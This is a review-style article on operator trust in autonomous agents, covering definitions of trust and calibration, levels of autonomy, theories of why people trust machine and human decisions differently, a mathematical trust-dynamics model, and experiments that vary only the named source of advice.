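# Operator trust in autonomous agents: how human and machine decisions compare in teams

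## What operator trust is, and what it means to compare human and machine decisions

Operator trust is the attitude of people who supervise or work beside machines toward the decisions those machines make. It is a subject of human factors research, the branch of engineering and psychology that studies how people work with equipment. Much of the evidence comes from aviation, military simulation and industrial control. Researchers study when operators accept a decision they did not make themselves, and whether it matters to them that a machine made it rather than another person.

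In a scenario adapted from a simulator experiment in *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022), an operator watches four unmanned surveillance aircraft on two screens, one with a map of the flight paths and the other with four live camera views. The aircraft fly themselves over desert roads and look for enemy forces, so that a supply convoy can take the safest route. One of them photographs a vehicle beside a house and labels it hostile. The operator has little time, three other cameras to watch and no way to find out who is in the vehicle. In the original experiment, the targets were soldiers rather than vehicles.

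### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable to it. The operator's goal is a safe route. The outcome is uncertain because the vehicle may belong to a farmer, and she is vulnerable because a wrong label can close a good road or send the convoy into an ambush. If she could verify every label without effort, she would not need trust. An "agent" can be a machine or a person, so she can trust the aircraft in the same sense as a human analyst who looked at the same photograph. Later reviews, including the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), use the same definition.

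The organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed a competing definition in 1995, describing trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor that party. *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, by Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, starts from this definition. Lee and See instead treat trust as an attitude, separate from willingness and action, because workload and self-confidence also affect those. They borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, the operator believes that this aircraft has made few mistakes today, feels confident in it, intends to accept its label, and clicks "confirm". A radio call at the wrong moment can prevent the click without changing the attitude. The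 two definitions also call for different questionnaire items: "this aircraft is dependable" suits an attitude, while "I would let this aircraft act unwatched" suits a willingness.

Trustworthiness is a property of the agent. Mayer and his co-authors divided it, for people, into ability, integrity and benevolence, and Lee and See use performance, process and purpose for machines. Performance is how often the aircraft's labels have been right. Process is how it arrives at a label, and whether that method suits a desert town. Purpose is what its designers built it for, and a classifier meant for tanks may label pickup trucks poorly. The operator has only her impressions of these qualities, so *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes perceived trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour. If an accurate aircraft makes its only mistake in the first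 minute, she may not trust it for the rest of the mission, even if it deserves her trust.

Reliance is what the operator does, whether she accepts the label, opens the photograph to check it, or overrides it. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. According to *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Biros and colleagues found in 2004 that people under heavy workload may use automation even when they trust it little. An operator could also fully trust an aircraft and still check its labels because her orders require it.

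### Calibration

Calibration is how closely an operator's trust matches what the agent can do. In the simulation, the aircraft correctly classified about 92 per cent of the targets they found, so an operator who expects roughly nine labels in ten to be right is well calibrated. She overtrusts the aircraft if she treats every label as certain, and undertrusts them if she rechecks every photograph as though its label were a guess. Lee and See call undertrust "distrust".

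Both errors have happened outside the laboratory. Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also cite paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so undermined the controllers' potential benefits. Relying on a machine that does not merit it is usually called misuse, and rejecting a capable machine is usually called disuse.

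A well-calibrated operator will still accept some wrong labels. If two labels in 24 are wrong, it may be sensible to accept most labels unchecked when checking takes her attention away from something more important. Assessing her calibration therefore requires a run of decisions, because a single bad acceptance is weak evidence of overtrust and a single lucky override is weak evidence of good judgement.

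Lee and See add two properties of trust, resolution and specificity, which matter more with four aircraft than with one. Resolution is how sharply an operator's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An operator who gives 7 out of 10 to an aircraft that is nearly always right and 6 to one that is wrong four times in ten has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. An operator with specific trust may rely on an aircraft to find targets but not to classify them, and may stop relying on it while dust covers the camera. An operator who holds one general opinion of "the drones" can judge their average capability correctly but still misjudge each aircraft.

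If operators trust a human analyst more than an aircraft, and the analyst labels targets better, their trust is well calibrated. A gap in trust suggests that it matters to operators whether the source is human or machine only when the two sources are equally reliable, or when the study compares trust in each source with that source's own record.

### Three comparisons

The claim that people trust machines less than people can rest on three quite different contrasts, and studies often run them together.

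One comparison is between another person's decision and a machine's. The operator receives the label "hostile" from the aircraft in one case and from a human analyst in the other. Lee and See describe an experiment of this kind that Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan ran in 2000. Participants operated a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump, some to an automatic controller and others to what they believed was another operator. The same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust fell quickly in both when the pump's performance declined, but people's reasons for handing over control differed. Trust was more closely tied to the decision when the recipient was the automation, while handing over to the supposed person depended partly on how participants thought others saw them.

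Trust in a person and trust in a machine are harder to compare cleanly when the two work in a real team. Bhatti and colleagues compared participants' trust in each other with their trust in an "AI" pilot, which a hidden experimenter played from a script (the Wizard of Oz method). The script included staged failures and had the pilot answer questions but never volunteer information, whereas the human teammates did volunteer it. Any difference in trust could therefore come from the pilot being presented as an AI or from how it behaved.

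Another contrast is between the operator's own decision and the machine's. Suppose she looks at the photograph and thinks the vehicle is civilian, but the aircraft has labelled it as something else. She then has to weigh her trust in the aircraft against her confidence in herself. Lee and Moray found in 1994 that operators leaned toward manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust in the system was low, and toward the automatic controller when their self-confidence was low. Self-confidence can also be biased. Liu, Fuld and Wickens (1993) gave people automation whose performance was based on their own behaviour and exactly as good, and they still had more confidence in themselves. Because this contrast doesn't involve a second person, it doesn't show whether an operator who overrules the aircraft would overrule a colleague just as readily.

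The remaining comparison is between a machine decision that a person approved and one that the machine carried out alone. The aircraft, the classifier and the label are the same in both cases, and only the need for the operator's confirmation changes. That affects her workload, her control, and when she can catch an error. One participant in *Teammates Instead of Tools* disliked having the drone make the choices and wanted to confirm them first. The complaint is about the drone acting without prior confirmation and has little to do with the labels, which were equally reliable in both cases.

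A result from one comparison may not hold for another, as an invented example shows. An operator rates her own labels at 9 out of 10, a colleague's at 6 and the aircraft's at 6. A study that compares the colleague with the aircraft finds no difference, while one that compares her with the aircraft finds a large one. A careless reader of the second study would conclude that she distrusts machines, although she trusts her colleague no more than the aircraft. If the aircraft were then allowed to confirm its own labels, her rating might stay at 6 while she checked half as many photographs, or it might drop to 4 because she no longer had the final say. Neither outcome would predict how she would regard a colleague who acted without asking. Finding that out would require an experiment that gives the person and the machine the same level of authority and varies that level for both.

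### Levels of autonomy

A machine's authority is a matter of degree. The standard scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. They proposed ten levels to counter what a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, describes as the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it acts if the operator consents, at level 7 it acts and then informs her, and from level 8 upward it acts without her in the loop. Critics objected that the scale gives designers no guidance, but according to the same book, Sheridan and Verplank never intended it to.

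*Teammates Instead of Tools* covers the range from level 1 to level 7 in four steps:

| Step | What the aircraft does | What the operator does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Finds and photographs the target | Chooses a label and confirms it | The target stays on the urgent list |
| Advice | Also suggests a label in a message | Chooses a label, with or without the advice, and confirms it | The target stays on the urgent list |
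| Consent | Also fills in the label | Confirms the label, or changes it and then confirms | The target stays on the urgent list |
| Veto | Also confirms the label itself | Reviews and corrects labels if she chooses | The aircraft's label stands |

The names "veto" and "consent" can mislead. "Veto" suggests that the operator can block a decision before it takes effect, but here the aircraft had already confirmed the label and she could only correct it afterwards. A late correction does little harm when the label is a mark on a map, but the delay would matter a great deal if the label released a weapon. "Consent" covers anything from looking carefully at the photograph to clicking once on an answer the aircraft has filled in, so a decision a person approved may involve very little of that person's judgement.

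Even under "manual" control, the aircraft flew themselves and found most of the targets. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) apply levels of automation separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. In these terms, information gathering stays highly automated across the experiment's four steps, which differ in who classifies the target and who makes the classification final. The levels don't measure how well the automation performs. A classifier that runs at the veto step may be less accurate than one that only gives advice. If a study raises autonomy and reliability together, researchers can't tell which of them changed the operator's trust.

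### Teammate or tool

Many of the experiments call the machine a teammate. The National Academies define a team as an interdependent group whose members have their own roles and responsibilities and pursue a common goal. Under this definition, an AI system can be a member if it takes on such a role and works interdependently with the others. *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review of the empirical literature, also requires the machine to have some self-direction, and found 76 articles that fit. On this view, a software pilot that plans the flight and negotiates altitude with the photographer is a teammate, while an autopilot that holds a heading is a tool.

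Researchers disagree about what counts as a teammate, and the four aircraft are a borderline case. *Teammates Instead of Tools* treats them as teammates. Kohn and colleagues reserve "human-autonomy team" for groups with distinct roles and mutual dependence, and they classify an operator who supervises several unmanned vehicles as one person with automation. Lee and See had a more basic reservation. Trust between people rests heavily on loyalty, good will and each party's awareness of how the other sees it. Automation has no intentions beyond those its designers built in, and it does not care whether the operator trusts it. In *Tools or Teammates?*, a discussion among human factors specialists, McCarthy (2023) welcomed a suggestion by Nancy Cooke, one of Bhatti's co-authors, that people might do better to think of machine teammates as members of another species. That would keep the idea of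 a shared task without assuming that the machine is a substitute human.

Calling the aircraft a teammate may lead a researcher to ask operators about its integrity and benevolence, which Kohn and colleagues regard as the human qualities that apply least well to machines. A low score on benevolence may mean only that the question made no sense to the operator.

### What researchers record

Kohn and colleagues sort measures of trust into three families. Questionnaires, usually given before or after a task, measure operators' perceptions of the agent, their general tendency to trust, or their trust itself. Behavioural measures record reliance, such as how often the operator accepts a label, checks it or takes over. Physiological measures are used to infer trust from bodily signals, such as brain activity. Each family has its own faults and captures a different part of the process, so two studies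 of "trust" may have measured different things. *Teammates Instead of Tools* used both a ten-point questionnaire rating after each mission and a behavioural measure, the number of photographs operators took by hand, which it treated as a sign of distrust.

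## Theories of why trust in a machine's decision may differ from trust in a person's

Suppose an operator receives the label "hostile" from an autonomous aircraft and then from a human analyst who has been right just as often. If her trust is well calibrated, she will trust both labels equally. Psychologists disagree about whether people do this. Some theories predict a difference in trust before she has seen either source at work, others after a source makes a mistake, and others only when the decision is a moral one.

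### Expecting a near-perfect machine

Dzindolet and colleagues argued in the early 2000s that people expect automation to work almost perfectly and therefore judge its errors harshly. Madhavan and Wiegmann built on this idea in their review, *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust* (2007). Alarcon (2021), in *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions*, a report for the US Air Force, explains the argument in terms of schemas, the existing beliefs people bring to a new agent. An operator knows that analysts get tired and make mistakes, so one wrong label from an analyst doesn't surprise her. The same error from an aircraft contradicts what she believed about machines, and she may decide that its classifier is faulty. This account predicts that she will trust the aircraft more than the analyst at first but lose more trust in it with each error.

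Dzindolet's own participants followed roughly this pattern. Abbass, Petraki and colleagues (2015), in *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, report that people who had never used an automated aid tended to think it trustworthy, but after some experience tended to neglect it even where it outperformed them. However, these participants were choosing between the aid and their own judgement, and had no colleague to compare it to.

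The later part of that course resembles algorithm aversion, which Dietvorst and colleagues named in 2015. It is a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it does better than people. According to *Robo-investment aversion*, the term originally applied only when people had seen the algorithm make a mistake. Algorithm appreciation is the opposite tendency, to give advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public* describes a possible cause called the "machine heuristic", a mental shortcut by which people assume that an algorithm is accurate or unbiased at certain tasks. The same operator could show appreciation before the first error and aversion after it, so a study that measures trust only once could find either.

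Some evidence contradicts both parts of the account. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, found that people trusted a human expert more than an AI and an AI more than a human novice, but forgave all three equally after errors. Their result also shows that whether people trust a machine more than a person can depend on the person's expertise.

### Treating machines as social actors

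The "computers are social actors" view, which Nass and Moon set out in 2000, predicts little difference between trust in a machine and trust in a person. Alarcon describes the experiments behind it, in which participants were polite to computers, returned favours to them and applied gender stereotypes to them. Participants said afterwards that computers have no feelings or sense of self. Nass and Moon concluded that people apply social habits to computers without thinking. If trust works the same way, the operator will react to the aircraft's mistake as she would to the analyst's.

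The theory concerns the rules people apply, so it allows the operator to rate a machine and a person differently. She presumably trusts a human expert more than a human beginner. If the aircraft seems to her like a beginner, she could apply the same rule and give it a lower rating, which would be consistent with the theory. A different reaction to the same mistake would be harder to reconcile with the theory if she thought the aircraft and the analyst were equally expert.

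The rival "unique-agent" hypothesis, from de Visser and colleagues, holds that people perceive machines differently from how they perceive other people, to a degree that depends on the machine's characteristics. Alarcon tested the two views with an investment game. Participants lent money to a partner, either a person or a robot, who followed a script to collect boxes in a virtual maze and then returned some of the proceeds. In the first study, the partner sometimes returned less than promised and participants could not see why. Trust in the robot and the person fell by similar amounts. In a later laboratory study, participants could see the reason. When the partner played badly, or collected boxes that benefited only itself, ratings of trustworthiness fell further for the robot than for the person, but the amounts lent fell equally for both.

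Alarcon suggests that people's beliefs about machines affect their trust only after they see why a partner failed. This would explain why the two laboratory studies differed, but not the online result, where participants saw the same kinds of failure and overall trustworthiness fell further for the human partner. The studies therefore don't clearly support either view. The first study found no difference, but this is weak evidence for the social view because a small study can easily miss a modest effect.

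### Moral decisions and perceived minds

Labelling a vehicle "hostile" can get someone killed, so it is a moral decision as well as a technical one. Some psychologists think people distrust machines with moral decisions because machines seem to lack a mind. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) traces this work to a 2007 survey by Gray and colleagues, who asked people about the mental faculties of 13 entities, including a baby, a robot and God. Two dimensions accounted for the answers. One was agency, which covers planning and acting, and the other was experience, which covers sensations and feelings.

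Bigman and Gray (2018) ran nine studies for *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*. In the first six, people were averse to machines making morally relevant driving, legal, medical and military decisions. This aversion was statistically linked to the belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel, and it persisted when the decisions turned out well. *Robo-investment aversion* contrasts it with algorithm aversion in the original sense, because people can object to a machine making moral decisions without having seen it err. This account therefore predicts lower trust in the machine from the start, but only for moral decisions.

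An operator may accept that the aircraft labels 92 per cent of targets correctly and still think that a machine shouldn't decide who counts as an enemy. Her trust in the aircraft could be high by Lee and See's definition, because she expects it to help her achieve her goal. Her objection is about who has the right to decide, and a better record might not weaken it. If a questionnaire's only question is "Would you want the machine to make this decision?", researchers can't distinguish this objection from a low opinion of the classifier.

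### Delegating to something without motives

A machine's apparent lack of a mind can also increase trust in it. An analyst may want to impress a commander or avoid blame, while an autonomous aircraft seems to have no interests of its own. *Rise of the machines* (Candrian and Scherer, 2022) starts from the finding that people delegate too little to other people, partly because delegating means giving up control. It links this to social risk, the risk of depending on what another person chooses to do. Across three studies, participants preferred delegating to an AI rather than a person, especially when the decision involved losses. In the third study, making the decision process transparent increased delegation to people but not to AI. This fits the idea that people worry about a human delegate's motives, although participants may have thought they already knew how the AI worked.

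Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, tested whether the preference extends to moral decisions. Participants could choose between a $5 donation for one child's mosquito net and a $7 donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children, or delegate the choice. The experimenters paid out one donation in ten. In a mostly student sample of 800, 17 per cent delegated when the delegate was an AI and 6.75 per cent when it was another participant. In larger samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8 and 18.3 per cent. Most people in every group made the choice themselves, and the human delegate was not an expert, so the results don't show that people would choose an AI over a trained analyst.

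The apparent conflict between these figures and Bigman and Gray may arise because the participants were in different positions. Someone can disapprove of machines making moral decisions in general and still delegate one to a machine when she would otherwise have to make it herself. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people delegate partly to shift responsibility. In the larger samples, real consequences raised delegation to the AI from 25.9 to 29.7 per cent and lowered delegation to a person from 20.7 to 15.9 per cent. But among the students who delegated to the AI, more said that it would decide better (44 per cent) than mentioned handing over responsibility (19 per cent). Among those who delegated to a person, 4 per cent said that the person would decide better and 44 per cent mentioned handing over responsibility, though this group contained only 27 people.

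Hüholt and Szech think some people adjust their beliefs to justify delegating. When an AI delegate was available, participants rated AI's ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 if the consequences were real and 2.63 if they were hypothetical. With a human delegate, whether the consequences were real made no difference to the ratings. The effect is small, but it suggests that Lee and See's sequence from belief to reliance can also be reversed, with the wish to rely on a machine shaping beliefs about it.

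People may also delegate to avoid punishment. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), decision-makers escaped punishment more easily when they delegated to a machine than to a person. An operator who expects this could hand a decision to an autonomous aircraft she doesn't trust. Delegation rates therefore measure reliance, and they are evidence of trust only if the study rules out other motives.

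### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

A source label can affect only some of the factors in an operator's trust. Marsh and Dibben divided trust into three layers. Hoff and Bashir's 2015 review of 127 studies, *Trust in Automation: Integrating Empirical Evidence on Factors That Influence Trust*, used these layers to organise the research on automation. Abbass and colleagues summarise the resulting model, which separates what an operator brings to an interaction from what she learns during it.

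Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust, which Hoff and Bashir link to culture, age, gender and personality. A human or machine label can't change this disposition during an experiment, but it may determine which tendency matters, since someone can be trusting toward people and wary of machines. Random assignment spreads such people evenly across the groups on average, but a small study can still have more of them in one group.

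Situational trust depends on the circumstances, including the operator's state. Describing the source of a decision as a person rather than a machine doesn't reduce the operator's workload, but workload may affect her trust in the two differently. Pearson (2016) asked 126 participants to choose the safest route for a military convoy when an automated tool and a person gave conflicting advice. Trust in the automation fell as workload increased, and trust in the person rose as perceived risk increased. The gap in trust might therefore be smaller in a quiet mission than in a busy, dangerous one.

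Learned trust comes from knowledge and experience. Hoff and Bashir divide it into what the operator believes before the interaction and what she learns from the agent's performance. Labelling an aircraft as controlled by a person or by a machine affects the earlier beliefs most directly, because the label reminds her of what she has heard about such aircraft. If the person and the machine then make the same decisions, she receives the same evidence about each, so the label can affect what she learns only by changing how much weight she gives that evidence.

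### A model of how trust changes with experience

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, provide a formula that keeps these effects apart. They represent trust at any moment as a beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each level of trust between 0 and 1 is. The average of the curve is the expected trust:

expected trust = (a + w·successes) / (a + b + w·successes + v·failures)

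Before the operator has seen any decisions, her expected trust is a / (a + b). The larger a + b is, the more firmly she holds this starting belief. Each success adds w to the top and bottom of the fraction, and each failure adds v to the bottom only. If v is larger than w, a failure carries more weight than a success.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who worked with four simulated surveillance drones. The drones were 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable at detecting threats, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model predicted each person's trust from the other 38 people's data, that person's first ten ratings and one in every ten of their later ratings. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two older models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139, although Guo and Yang had simplified both to use only the drones' performance.

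Failures generally affected trust more than successes did in these data. That doesn't support the theory that people lose more trust after a machine's failure than after a person's, because every source in the experiment was a machine. People may well give extra weight to human failures too. The model also fitted some participants badly. Four reported almost no trust whatever the drones did, and others' trust swung in ways their drones' record didn't explain.

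In a hypothetical example, w is 1 and the operator's trust starts at 0.90 for the machine (a = 9, b = 1) and 0.70 for the person (a = 7, b = 3). Each then makes eight correct decisions and two wrong ones. If v is 1 for both, her trust ends at 17/20, or 0.85, for the machine and 15/20, or 0.75, for the person. The gap has halved, but she still trusts the machine more. If v is 3 for the machine, so that each of its failures counts three times, her trust in it ends at 17/24, or 0.71, which is below her trust in the person.

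We can't tell from a single rating at the end which process produced it. Suppose another operator starts with less trust in the machine, at 0.62, and counts each failure only once. She also ends at 0.71 after ten decisions. The table adds her case and extends the record to 100 decisions, with the same share of successes.

| Source and penalty | Start | If the first decision is wrong | After 8 successes, 2 failures | After 80 successes, 20 failures | Long-run level |
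|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, failures count once | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Machine, failures count once | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Machine, failures count three times | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Machine, lower start, failures count once | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Trust settles in the long run at r·w / (r·w + (1 − r)·v), where r is the share of correct decisions, and w and v are the weights the operator gives to correct and incorrect ones. The formula doesn't include a or b, which represent the starting belief, so the effect of that belief fades with experience, but the extra weight on failures continues to lower trust. An operator who counts each failure three times and each success once will settle at 0.57 for a machine that is right eight times in ten, even with more experience.

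### Telling a starting belief from a penalty

The simplest way to measure a difference in starting belief is to ask participants for a rating after they learn whether the source is a person or a machine, but before they see any decisions. Measuring the penalty requires repeated ratings while both sources produce the same sequence of successes and failures. Alarcon's hypotheses make the same distinction between the intercept, the level at which trust begins, and the slope, the rate at which it changes.

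Trust in a machine can fall more steeply than trust in a person even when people penalise both equally. In the table, when failures count once for both, a first error lowers trust in the machine by 0.08 and trust in the person by 0.06, because trust in the machine started higher. Both falls are one eleventh of the starting level. When the machine's failures count three times, trust in it falls by three thirteenths, or 23 per cent. Comparing proportional losses removes the effect of the higher start, but a researcher who compares only the raw falls could conclude that people penalise machines more harshly when they don't.

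Proportional losses are also ambiguous, because a large one can come from a loosely held belief as well as from a heavier penalty. An operator with a = 3 and b = 1/3 also starts at 0.90, and a single failure that counts once lowers her trust to 0.69, exactly as the triple penalty does. The next success distinguishes the two cases, because it raises the loosely held trust to 0.75 but trust under the triple penalty to only 0.71. A study therefore needs ratings after successes as well as failures, preferably over a long record. The gap in trust between person and machine will eventually close if only the starting beliefs differ. If the machine's failures carry more weight, a gap will remain, or will open even when both started with equal trust.

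A moral objection like the one Bigman and Gray describe might not fit the formula, because it need not depend on the machine's record. To test for such an objection, researchers could show two groups the same record, then have one group classify vehicles for a traffic survey and the other classify them as military targets. If a gap between trust in the machine and trust in a person persisted only in the military task, even when neither made errors, it would be hard to explain as a penalty for failure. Participants would also need to rate separately how accurate they think the source is and whether it should be making the decision.

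All of these tests depend on the operator finding out whether each decision was right. Guo and Yang also assume this and treat every outcome as an immediately visible success or failure. An operator who never learns who was in the vehicle can't count the decision as either one. Her trust may then stay close to the initial level set by the label "aircraft" or "analyst".

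## Experiments that change only the named source of a decision

Source-label experiments isolate the effect of a label such as "aircraft" or "analyst". Researchers give all participants the same advice but tell some that it came from a person and others that it came from a machine. Any reliable difference in their responses must therefore come from what they believe about the source.

In a source-label experiment, the advice also agrees with the operator equally often under both labels. A real analyst with the same training as the operator would probably share more of her opinions than a machine would, and she might trust him more for that reason alone.

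Some researchers show each participant only one label, human or machine. This makes it harder for participants to guess the purpose of the study, but it takes a large sample to even out chance differences between the groups. Others show each participant both labels on different items, and rotate the labels so that every item appears under each one across participants. This needs fewer people, because researchers can compare the same person's responses under both labels, but it draws attention to the contrast between human and machine.

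In most of these experiments, participants never learn whether the advice was right. The results therefore measure the starting belief in Guo and Yang's formula, but provide little evidence of how heavily people penalise a source for its failures.

### Where the machine label lowers acceptance

Security analysts often have to act on warnings they can't verify. Van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026) recreated this situation in *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* with 57 master's students in computer science, who had three hours of training the day before. Each student read eight shortened reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre about software flaws and judged how likely attackers were to exploit them. Every report ended with a recommendation to rate the likelihood as "medium" or "high". Four recommendations named a senior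 analyst with over 15 years of experience as the source, and four named "HackHunter", an established algorithm with high accuracy scores.

Students disagreed more often with recommendations attributed to the algorithm than with those attributed to the analyst. The odds of disagreement were about 1.9 times as high (p = .001), with a wide plausible range of 1.3 to 2.8. If students had rejected half of the analyst's recommendations, for example, a ratio of 1.9 would mean that they rejected about 66 per cent of the algorithm's.

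The researchers deliberately made half of the recommendations wrong by replacing the Centre's own rating with the other one. The students were not clearly better than chance at noticing. Their odds of disagreeing were about 1.4 times as high for a wrong recommendation as for a correct one, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = .07). In this task, the name on a recommendation influenced the students at least as clearly as its correctness did.

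However, students did not think the algorithm was more biased. Their bias ratings for the two sources differed by less than 0.01 points on a five-point scale, and an equivalence test confirmed that the ratings were close. Ratings rose by 0.58 points when a student disagreed with a recommendation, whichever source it came from. A questionnaire about bias would therefore not have detected the label's effect on what students accepted.

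Van Gerwen and colleagues call their experiment preliminary, and its sample was small. Each student made eight judgements, but the main regression has no term for differences between students, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the reported range.

The effect was smaller for ethical advice, in a much larger sample. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) compared the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's answers to 20 dilemmas from his New York Times column, "The Ethicist", with answers from the language model GPT-4, which was given one of his replies as a style guide. Each of the 642 participants chose the more useful answer to each of five dilemmas. One group saw both answers with their true sources, and another saw both without sources.

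Participants chose the AI's answer over the expert's in 53.7 per cent of cases when they didn't know the sources, and in 46.8 per cent when they did. Hiding the sources multiplied the odds of choosing the AI by 1.38 (p = .005).

A third group saw the dilemmas but no answers, and said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI in only 27.4 per cent of cases. Meincke and colleagues point out that this group answered a different question, because it chose an adviser while the other two judged which text was more useful. The gap between this group and the others therefore doesn't show that reading the AI's advice overcame most of people's reluctance to use it. Only the comparison between the group that was shown the sources and the group that wasn't measures the effect of naming the source.

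A third experiment tested health advice on 1,502 American adults. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) attributed the same messages to a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. Each participant saw only one source. Participants rated the nurse's advice at 3.53 out of 5 for credibility, compared with 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. When asked whether the patient should follow the advice, they gave the nurse 3.36 out of 4, the AI nurse 3.20 and ChatGPT 3.22.

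Landrum and colleagues also varied the message. Some participants read advice that fitted common expectations, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. Others read accurate advice that didn't, such as treating the discomfort as acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. When participants judged whether to follow the advice, the type of message explained about 5 per cent of the variation that other factors in the analysis left unexplained, and the source explained about 1 per cent. For credibility, each explained about 3 per cent. The common summary that the message matters more than the source therefore holds only for following the advice.

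These figures cover only people who noticed the label, because the researchers excluded anyone who couldn't correctly name the source. An operator who is busy with other cameras may not notice where a recommendation came from, in which case the label would affect her less.

### Where the label makes little difference

Sports forecasts gave a different result. Shortly before the 2024 Olympic Games, Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, asked 273 people to estimate each team's chance of winning in men's football, handball and field hockey. They recruited mainly among people active in those sports. For some matches, participants first saw a percentage attributed to an expert or an AI. The researchers had actually calculated all of these percentages from betting odds, then raised or lowered them so that the high and low versions differed by about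 15 points.

This method measures trust through anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen. If participants trust the AI more than the expert, a number attributed to the AI should shift their estimates more. Seeing the high number instead of the low one raised estimates by 4.75 points on average, about a third of the difference between the two numbers. The increase was about 5.4 points when the numbers were attributed to the AI and 4.1 when they were attributed to the expert, but a difference of this size could easily have arisen by chance (p = .156).

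The result makes a strong aversion to the AI unlikely in this task, but it doesn't prove that the label had no effect. The margin of error around the gap extends from about 3 points more influence for the AI to about half a point more for the expert.

Participants were also slightly more confident in their own estimates after seeing a number from the AI, by 0.10 on a six-point scale. This difference was statistically reliable across the whole sample, but it came almost entirely from field hockey, where it was 0.29. It was close to zero in football and handball, so this is weak evidence that an AI label makes people more confident in general.

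When asked at the end which information had helped them most, 29 per cent of participants named the expert and 17 per cent named the AI. About half said that neither had helped, although their estimates had also shifted towards the numbers. The stated preference for the expert therefore didn't match the two sources' influence on the estimates. Wunderlich and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed in hindsight that they would have given the same estimates anyway.

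### Military identification and officers' views

The large experiment closest to the operator's task of identifying targets is in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), where people identified aircraft with help from a human analyst or an algorithm. Horowitz and Kahn were studying algorithm aversion and automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, and expected both to depend on how much a person knows about AI.

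*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a later comparison with West Point cadets, describes the sample as 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents first made an identification on their own. They then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Because the researchers recorded the first answer, they could distinguish people who followed the advice from those who had already reached the same conclusion. Van Gerwen's students gave only a final judgement, so some of those who "agreed" with a recommendation may have ignored it.

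Horowitz and Kahn found a nonlinear relationship between people's knowledge of AI and their reliance on it. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to be averse to it. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. A label such as "AI" may therefore have opposite effects on different people, and an average across the sample could hide both.

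There is much less evidence about military professionals than about survey respondents from the general public, who are not operators. Lushenko, sometimes with Sparrow, has studied attitudes to AI in military samples. According to Kahn and colleagues, some of these samples trusted AI in theory but had a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". These views are compatible, because an officer can expect a classifier to be accurate and still want a person to approve each strike.

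Surveys of this kind record attitudes towards AI in general. They can't show whether an officer would reject a label from an aircraft but accept the same label from an analyst. The sports forecasts give reason not to assume she would, because the source that people called helpful was not the one that influenced their estimates more.

### Agreement with one's own choice

People who have already made a decision tend to compare any advice with it. In the Moment, a research programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), investigates the related question of whether people will delegate more readily to an AI that makes the choices they would have made themselves. It concentrates on problems where experts disagree and no answer is clearly right, such as combat triage, the ranking of casualties for treatment.

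*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study for the programme. The researchers recruited 263 civilians with no medical or triage experience, most of them through Reddit. Participants read about two casualties and decided whom to treat. They then read a similar case, with different injuries and causes, in which an artificial decision-maker had made either the same kind of choice or the opposite one. Finally, they rated how much they trusted the decision-maker.

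Agreement increased trust. The odds of giving a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the decision-maker had made the same choice as the participant (p = .02). This figure applies to participants who had to press a button to see the AI's explanation. The estimate was about 2.0 for those who saw an explanation automatically and about 2.6 for those who saw none, but neither differed reliably from 1.87. Trust also appeared lower without any explanation, though this result could be due to chance (p = .10).

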